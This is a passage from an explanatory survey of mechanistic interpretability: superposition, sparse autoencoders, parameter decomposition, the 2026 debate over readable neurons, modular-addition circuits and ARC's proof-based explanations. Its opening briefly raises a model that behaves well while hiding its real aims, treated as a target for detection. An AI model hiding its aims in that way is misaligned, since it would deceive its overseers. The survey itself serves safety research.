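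The combination would be most useful in cases like Gao's, where a well-behaved model may be hiding its real aims. Observers who rely on behavior alone may discover those aims only when the model acts on them, while a reliable log could reveal them earlier. But researchers can trust a log entry only if they understand the part of the mechanism it came from, so they would still have to do much of the reverse engineering that the intentional stance seemed to make unnecessary.

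## Whether networks have parts that people can read

Researchers have to divide a network into parts before they can read a belief from its mechanism or explain the network by its design. They have tried single neurons, features that correspond to directions among the activations, and components of the parameters. Most of the field gave up on neurons in the early 2020s. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that this was a mistake, but others dispute their evidence.

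### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The neuron is an obvious candidate for a readable part because the architecture treats it as a separate unit. Each neuron has its own weights and a single activation, so researchers can collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. This worked for the curve detectors in InceptionV1 but failed for a neuron in the same network that responded to both cats and cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

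Neurons in language models looked even harder to read. *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in 2023 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, studied a small model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A rater scored how well a sample of the neurons could be explained. Cammarata reports that the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

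Directions sometimes explain a network better than individual neurons do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with its most important principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The principal components gave a more complete account of the network, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret.

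A neuron can look polysemantic because the network's features don't line up with its neurons. If a network stores one feature in the sum of two neurons' activations and another in their difference, both neurons respond to both features. But there are only two features for two neurons, and anyone who finds the right directions can read each feature separately. Superposition is the stronger hypothesis that the network stores more features than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, although superposition among neurons does make them polysemantic.

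### Three features in two numbers

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed how superposition could work, using a toy model. The model takes a list of features, *x*, compresses it into a shorter list of numbers, *h*, and tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

*W* is a table of weights, and each column is the direction in which the model stores one feature. *Wᵀ* is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so the model reads each feature along the same direction. The list *b* holds a constant for each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, and errors on more important features count for more.

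Suppose there are three features, each either on (1) or off (0), and *h* has only two numbers. The model can store the features as three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is on, *h* is (1, 0). Reading *h* along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros. The reconstruction is 1, 0, 0, which matches the original features exactly. The reconstruction is also exact when only the second or only the third feature is on.

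When the first two features are on together, *h* is (0.5, 0.87), and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). The features interfere with each other, and the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. When all three are on, the arrows cancel out, so the model reconstructs only zeros and the error is 3.

The model could avoid interference by giving two features a number each and ignoring the third, but it would then make an error of 1 whenever the third feature is on. If each feature is on 10% of the time, independently of the others, sharing the space produces an average error of 0.0165, compared with 0.1 for ignoring a feature. If each is on half the time, sharing produces 0.56 and ignoring a feature produces 0.5. So superposition has the lower error when features are rare. Most things a language model might represent, such as Balzac's wedding, come up in few texts.

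With more features, the constants become useful. Five arrows spaced evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is on, each of its neighbors gets a false reading of 0.31. A constant of −0.31 removes the false readings but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Longer arrows and a larger constant can bring it back to 1.

The toy model shows that superposition is possible and when it helps, but not that real networks use it. Elhage and colleagues thought the best way to check was to compare the toy model's predictions with what researchers had seen of polysemantic neurons in real networks. If researchers had misread those neurons, the hypothesis would lose much of its support.

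### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features share neurons, researchers need a way to separate them again, which is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder. They run the original model on a large amount of text, record the activations of one layer, and train the autoencoder to rewrite each list of activations, *a*, as a list of feature strengths, *f*, from which it can reconstruct *a*:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

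a′ = W₂f + b₂

penalty = (squared difference between a and a′) + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The list *f* is longer than *a*, so it can hold more features than there are neurons. The autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* split 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Each column of *W₂* is the direction for one feature, and together these columns form the dictionary. Gradient descent finds the features by reducing the penalty, without anyone specifying them in advance.

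Training penalizes the sum of strengths, so the autoencoder tends to use few features at a time. In the toy model, the arrow for the second feature is (−0.5, 0.87). Describing it with a dictionary of only the two axes and their opposites takes strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. A dictionary that contains the arrow itself needs a strength of only 1, so training favors that dictionary.

The number λ sets how strongly the penalty favors short descriptions over accurate ones. Suppose a single feature is present with a strength of 1 and the dictionary contains its exact direction. If the autoencoder gives the feature a strength of *f*, the penalty is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, and it gives a strength of 0 to any feature whose true strength is below 0.1. A lower λ reduces these errors but makes more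 features active at once, so each description is harder to read. Later autoencoders limited the number of active features in other ways, but shorter descriptions were still less accurate.

The first results were encouraging. Raters scored the features in *Towards Monosemanticity* much higher than neurons, without knowing which they were looking at. However, the autoencoders' reconstructions left out a lot of what the models used. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with the best autoencoder's version usually made the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because papers reported the rise in loss on an ordinary scale, which can make a large drop in ability look small.

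A more basic doubt is whether the features belong to the network at all. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the method made so many comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. These explanations may reflect patterns in the text that a random network preserves in its activations.

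Sparse autoencoders also rely on the assumption that a feature is a fixed direction and that a higher activation means more of the same thing. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with steering vectors. He found a single direction that steered a model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also found two directions that steered toward one task each, but toward an unrelated third task when he added both. Hewitt had searched for directions that would do this, so the experiments don't show that models use directions this way on their own. He replies that nobody has explained why the directions other methods find are any more natural. Even so, researchers can't assume that a direction has the same effect at every strength.

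### Dividing up the parameters

Even a perfect dictionary of activations would not show how the network computes them. In Olah's comparison with software, someone who watches only the activations sees the contents of memory change but not the instructions that change them. For example, given inputs of 3 and 1, a neuron with weights of 0.8 and −0.4 outputs 2, and so does a neuron that subtracts the second input from the first, with weights of 1 and −1. A dictionary trained on examples like this one would contain the same feature for both neurons. Only the weights show that, given 5 and 4, the first neuron would output 2.4 and the second would output 1.

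Bushnaq adds that the features a model computes with don't have to form a dictionary for its activations. An autoencoder might therefore describe the activations well and still miss those features.

Bushnaq and others have developed methods that divide the parameters instead. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, from 2025, trains a set of components to add up to all of a network's original parameters. Training also makes each component as simple as possible and keeps the number that the network needs for any one input small. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the components that have the largest estimated effects and checks that the output stays nearly the same.

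Suppose that a layer has two inputs and two outputs. One output is twice the first input plus the second, and the other is the first input plus twice the second. Suppose also that the inputs are always either equal, like 4 and 4, or opposite, like 4 and −4. The layer turns 4 and 4 into 12 and 12, and leaves 4 and −4 unchanged. With one row for each output, its weights split into two components:

| | Weight on first input | Weight on second input |
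|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, first output | 2 | 1 |
| Whole layer, second output | 1 | 2 |
| "Tripling" component, first output | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Tripling" component, second output | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "Copying" component, first output | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "Copying" component, second output | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the tripling component contributes to the output when the inputs are equal, and only the copying component contributes when they are opposite. Many other pairs of components add up to the same weights, but a typical pair would need both components for every input. The original weights of 2 and 1 don't show that the layer does two separate jobs.

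Attribution-based parameter decomposition needs a lot of computation because each component can be as large as the whole network, and its gradient estimates can be wrong. Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, uses much smaller components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction within a single layer. It trains an extra network to predict which components matter for a given input, then reduces the others by random amounts, sometimes to zero, and requires the output to stay the same. The randomness guards against errors such as two components that each look unnecessary only because the other can compensate.

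Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, has since published another method, VPD. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD found fewer components in use in the neuron layers than there are neurons. If that is right, each component could have its own neuron, and superposition would be unnecessary. But these components also come without labels, so people still have to work out what each one does.

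### Cammarata's case for neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire published his essay arguing that he and other researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. In 2019, he and Olah had found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons, where later neurons could retrieve it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

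Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition caused polysemantic neurons, smaller networks should mix more unrelated things in each neuron, because they have less room. According to Cammarata, their neurons instead covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has a neuron for each kind. The size experiment is his best evidence, because the two hypotheses predict different results, but it only covers networks that classify images.

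For language models, Cammarata relies on what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each neuron in this model computes two weighted sums. It passes one through a gate, which turns most negative numbers into values near zero, and multiplies the result by the other. If the gate outputs 3 and the other sum is −2, the activation is −6. Activations can therefore be strongly positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole" because the two can have different jobs. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

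Cammarata thinks many neurons look polysemantic because what they detect branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

The 90% figure depends on how researchers count, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a researcher who includes its weak activations will find more meanings. An automated tool also listed extra meanings for this neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text and did not detect that the neuron often fires just before the word "boat". In the smaller samples that Cammarata examined closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

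### Measuring what neurons do

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports measurements to support the essay. The team also works at Goodfire and includes Cammarata. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of these groups.

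The team first asked how many neurons matter at a time. For each token in each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones it affects, and grouped these connections into "modes". Judging a neuron by its connections can separate functions that look alike or combine ones that look different. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron responded mainly to Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team agrees that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

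Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested whether the descriptions could predict the neurons' behavior. Given a description, a model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since almost any description of a *Titanic* neuron would distinguish a passage about the ship from a random one. In a harder test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the agents had found what the neurons respond to.

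inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the first result holds for other models. This study fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for each token. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and 17 were dense, which means that they use all their neurons for every token.

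In each of the four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed for each token still rose about 20-fold:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
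| Qwen3 | 600 million to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need about 33 days without a break to go through the 286,000 neurons behind one token. Most of those neurons probably matter little to any one question about the token, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work by the research group Transluce with finding small, faithful circuits made of neurons. But a complete explanation does not get shorter just because the share of neurons involved falls.

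The 92.2% figure also partly reflects how Tigges and colleagues counted. They left untouched a shared expert that the model uses for every token. inneratom-ai calculates that with this expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If researchers rank all the active neurons together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same limit. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

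### Judging a neuron by its output

The residual stream is a list of numbers at each position in the text that each layer reads and adds to. A neuron passes on information by adding its own fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at what neurons add to the stream as well as what activates them. Both work at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship program.

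One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes "John" a more likely answer both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by the topics that activate it. An automated description of what activates it does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to read what neurons add. The lens averages how small changes in a middle layer affect the model's later output and translates the result into words. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

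The 1% is not directly comparable with Cammarata's figures, because a neuron could add unrelated concepts in different texts without adding them at once. The result also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise at some positions in the text corrupts the lens's averages, and that an improved lens more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

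*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Because neurons can be used without first training a dictionary, these results are a practical reason to use them even if some remain unclear.

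### What would settle the dispute

The critics objected mainly to how much Cammarata had concluded. Newsroom America (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, wrote that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

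Potts's complaint is fair for some of the examples. Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. This may be true, but people can find something in common between almost any two pictures, much as they can invent a purpose for almost any trait. A better test would be to show the network V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, and pictures of cats with the V removed.

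Goodfire also has a financial interest in the result. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That interest makes Shone and Dunlap's results, which come from outside Goodfire, more valuable.

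To test the 90% figure, researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as one job and which activations are too weak to include. The raters should not know whether they are rating a real neuron, a random direction or a neuron from an untrained network. If random directions scored nearly as well, the figure would show little about neurons. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons with random directions, and inneratom-ai is planning a labeling study to test Cammarata's claim.

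Weak activations are especially important because superposition might occur there. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses an earlier attempt to make neurons more readable by changing the rule that computes their activations. It suggests that the resulting models had two tiers of features. Features that matched single neurons dominated whenever they were present, while features spread over many neurons had a large effect only when no single-neuron feature was active. Someone who studied only the strongest activations of such a model would find the single-neuron features and miss the others. A small average rise in loss doesn't rule this out, since the damage might be concentrated in a few kinds of text.

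The choice of text matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people turned to interpretability to anticipate behavior in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters proposes testing neuron descriptions on nonsense, malicious prompts, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does.

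Both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects a well-trained model near its full capacity to use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons that write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons per number, so the need to compress is much greater in the stream. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

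### From parts to connections

Even if every neuron had a clear label, the labels would not explain how the neurons work together. The John neuron shows what one part contributes to an answer. To explain why the model gave that answer, researchers would also have to know which earlier neurons activated the John neuron and what later neurons did with its output.

The connections between neurons are hard to read because they run through the crowded residual stream. Suppose one neuron writes along the arrow (1, 0) and a later one reads along (−0.5, 0.87). The strength of their connection is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, even if one handles French verbs and the other telephone numbers. If the two are never active in the same text, the connection has no effect, but it looks like part of the design in the weights.

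*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls these connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. Even perfectly readable features would have interference weights, because the features would still have to share the residual stream. In Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's researchers had already found many connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

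Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a simpler setting by training a language model with only one layer and dividing its computation into connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored each connection by how much it changes the model's outputs and whether the change improves or worsens the model's predictions. If researchers could reliably identify the interference, they could remove it and keep a much smaller set of useful connections, which would be more like a circuit diagram than a list of labeled parts.

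## How far very small networks have been explained

Researchers have come closest to a complete circuit diagram in networks that do only one small task. With these networks, researchers know the right answer for every input, can often test every input, and don't have to separate the task from thousands of others. The best-known case is a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after the sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113.

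### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained this network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons. Each number was a separate token, with nothing to show that 8 comes after 7. The network soon memorized the training pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. The researchers write that they "fully reverse engineer" the method it learned. Years later, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete reverse engineering.

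The network treats numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. A clock adds modulo 12, so eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, and adding hours means adding turns. The network represents a number *a* by the coordinates of a point on the circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where *w* is the angle of one step. It combines two numbers using standard trigonometric identities:

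cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score, using another identity:

score = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The highest score therefore goes to the *c* that equals a + b after subtracting any full turns.

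In the clock sum 7 + 8, for example, the two numbers are at 210 and 240 degrees, with coordinates of about (−0.87, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The score of each answer c is then 0 × cos(30c) + 1 × sin(30c), with the angles in degrees. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbors 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

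With 113 positions on the circle, neighboring answers would have almost the same score. The network solves this by using several step sizes at once. At frequency *k*, each step covers k/113 of the circle, and the network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. No single frequency would be enough. At frequency 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.99 at frequency 35, which brings its total to about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. An answer that is off by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but below −0.5 at frequency 52. When the network adds the scores for all five frequencies, the right answer is well ahead of every other.

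The identities require the network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), which a neuron can't do directly because it only adds up weighted inputs. Attention can, because it multiplies its shares by values, and both depend on the two numbers. Two of the four heads do this multiplication for one frequency each. The other two mostly strengthen the coordinates, and the neurons complete the calculation.

### Checks and gaps

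Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. A simple formula with a single frequency closely matched the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same method with three or four frequencies, though not the same ones.

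The explanation also showed how grokking, the sudden improvement on new pairs, came about. Nanda and colleagues tested partly trained copies of the network using only the five frequencies, and found that performance improved steadily long before the jump. The circle method had developed gradually alongside the memorized answers, and the jump came as training removed those answers.

This is strong evidence that the network uses the circle method to produce its answers. However, the network improves when researchers delete everything outside their explanation, so they have explained a cleaner version of the network, not quite the original. The remaining 79 neurons are still largely unexplained.

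Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the earlier work described what enters and leaves the neuron layer but not how the neurons turn one into the other. They studied a variant of the network that adds modulo 59, gives both numbers fixed, equal attention, and solves the sum in a slightly different way. Its neurons receive the average of two points on the circle. The angle of that average is halfway between the angles of the two points, so the neurons have to double it to represent the sum.

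Each neuron responds most strongly to one angle and pushes the output towards twice that angle. If the halfway angle is 50 degrees, neurons tuned to about 50 degrees are the most active and push the output towards 100, while those tuned to angles more than 90 degrees away are inactive. The neurons' preferred angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with a row of rectangles, one for each neuron. The true area is exactly the score the network needs, and the network's estimates were off by 3% to 5% on average. The neurons' frequencies fitted this pattern completely in 100 of the 151 networks the team trained.

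*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that a similar design works for modular addition. In the proof, idealized networks built by hand from cosine or square waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. A trained network with a few hundred neurons could still depart from this design.

Finding such a design depends on having the right mathematics. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to use a less readable method than those that add, because their weights involved nearly all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that one of these networks turns multiplication into addition with a form of logarithm. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are second and third on this list, we add their places and read off the fifth entry, 5, which is the remainder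 when 12 is divided by 7. Once the researchers relabeled the numbers in this way, they needed only a few frequencies to describe the network, so its apparent disorder had come from the earlier method of analysis.

### Scoring an explanation by proof

Ablations usually show how a network does on average, so they can miss rare failures. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. Each proof consists of a calculation on the weights and an argument that its result can never exceed the true accuracy. Running every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long, while proving that accuracy is at least 0% needs no calculation. A good explanation should allow a proof of a high bound with a short calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi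 note that researchers can use this test to score any causal explanation of a network, however they arrived at it.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the numbers 3, 10, 11 and 12, the head gives about 73% of its attention to 12, 21% to 11 and 6% to 10, so 12 gets the most support.

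The team wrote 102 versions of the proof, which used this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the main pattern:

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as one group | 70.2% | about 2 million |

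The second proof saves work because if one of these networks is right on certain simplified lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full list they came from. The third proof also relies on the finding that larger numbers get more attention. It groups together all the numbers well below the largest one and assumes that copying any of them does as much damage as copying the worst one. An ablation would use an average, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, so the accuracy it guarantees is much lower than the true accuracy. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost no accuracy.

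Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but the quality of the explanation also mattered. Some proofs replaced the attention calculation with the rule that attention depends only on a number's size. Among those of the same length, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks whose attention followed the rule more closely. The team couldn't shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying, which they attributed partly to not understanding how the weights carry it out. Researchers can therefore use a proof to find gaps in their explanation that a high score on an ablation test may hide.

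The main obstacle was how small errors add up. If 100 errors of size 1 all point the same way, they total 100, but if their directions are random, they typically total about 10. A proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can explain why the errors cancel. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each table of weights behind the attention calculation, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many networks, no short, readable explanation exists for why such errors cancel.

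Yip and colleagues had the same trouble with their rectangles. They could prove, without running every pair of numbers, that the network's estimates were off by at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% means the explanation has some value, but the actual error was less than a tenth of that bound. They knew that errors in neighboring rectangles partly cancel, but had no efficient way to calculate by how much.

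### Ten parameters, and then 432

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, has since moved to a standard based on typical rather than worst-case behavior. It counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate estimate of the network's performance, calculated from the weights rather than from test runs. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks for testing this idea. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

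ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time, computing their neurons' new activations from the previous activations and the new number. The smallest of the three networks ARC describes has two neurons and 10 parameters, and it takes lists of only two numbers.

ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version in which every weight is 1 or −1. If the list is 3, 1, the first neuron has an activation of 3 after the first number, and the second has 0. When the network reads the 1, the first neuron gets −3 + 1 = −2, which becomes 0, and the second gets 3 − 1 = 2. An active second neuron means the second number is the smaller one, which is correct. If the list were 1, 3, the first neuron would end at 2 and the second at 0. The final activations are the same as those of the two-neuron circuit that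 measures the distance between two numbers, but this network computes them in two steps.

The hand-built network is always right, but the trained one makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC found that, for some lists, the trained network compares the two numbers using weights that differ by about one part in 2,000, so it can go wrong when the numbers are nearly equal. From this difference, ARC calculated an error rate very close to the measured one, and few explanations of any network have predicted its failures so accurately.

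ARC judges whether the explanation is complete by counting the coincidences that the explanation assumes. A weight being positive when it could equally have been negative counts as one bit of surprise, like a coin landing heads. Two quantities matching to one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. The explanation of the 10-parameter network relies on the signs of all 10 weights, the sizes of four of them, four further comparisons and two close matches, for a total of 10 + 4 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. ARC thinks training plausibly required about this many choices to produce such an accurate network. If so, the explanation fully accounts for the network's accuracy.

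The 32-parameter network is 98.5% accurate on lists of three numbers. ARC analyzed it in a similar way, but used approximate symmetries among the weights to avoid checking each case separately. ARC also built an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

The method stops working on the next network ARC studied closely, which has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, takes lists of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its neurons do. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far. If the list begins 2, 5, 3, one neuron rises to 5, and the other shows how far each new number exceeds the previous maximum. Others work out the largest number when one position is left out, which helps find the second-largest number because it becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. The remaining 11 neurons have many connections to each other, and the errors in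 ARC's approximate descriptions grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC also used the idea of leaving out one position to build a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate, but it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design.

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as one can by running it on random lists. This is hard because running it on only about 450 random lists gives a typical error of one percentage point. Readers who took up the challenge found more structure in the network, including a formula that closely fits the activations of four neurons. But they learned much of this by observing the network as it ran, and ARC wants an estimate derived from the weights.

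Estimates of this kind would be most valuable for failures that are too rare to find by testing. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion conversations, a million test conversations will probably miss it. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director plans to use mechanistic explanations to detect and correct misalignment, and calls the plan "an ambitious bet".

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes some progress on the method by describing a way to calculate how a network's layers transform the whole range of its inputs at once. For the same amount of arithmetic, this estimates the network's average output more accurately than running the network on sampled inputs. But the result is for wide, untrained networks with random weights. Random weights are easier to describe statistically than weights that training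 has adjusted to each other, and an explanation of the 432-parameter network would have to capture those adjustments.

### Networks trained to be readable

ARC did not restrict how its networks used their weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained small language models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the most extreme models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

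The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right choice, when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on that task, so the model depended on the circuit.

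One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit works as follows:

1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. When the text is about to end, an attention head finds the position where the first neuron responded.
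3. The head copies the second neuron's value from that position. If the value is positive, the model writes a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

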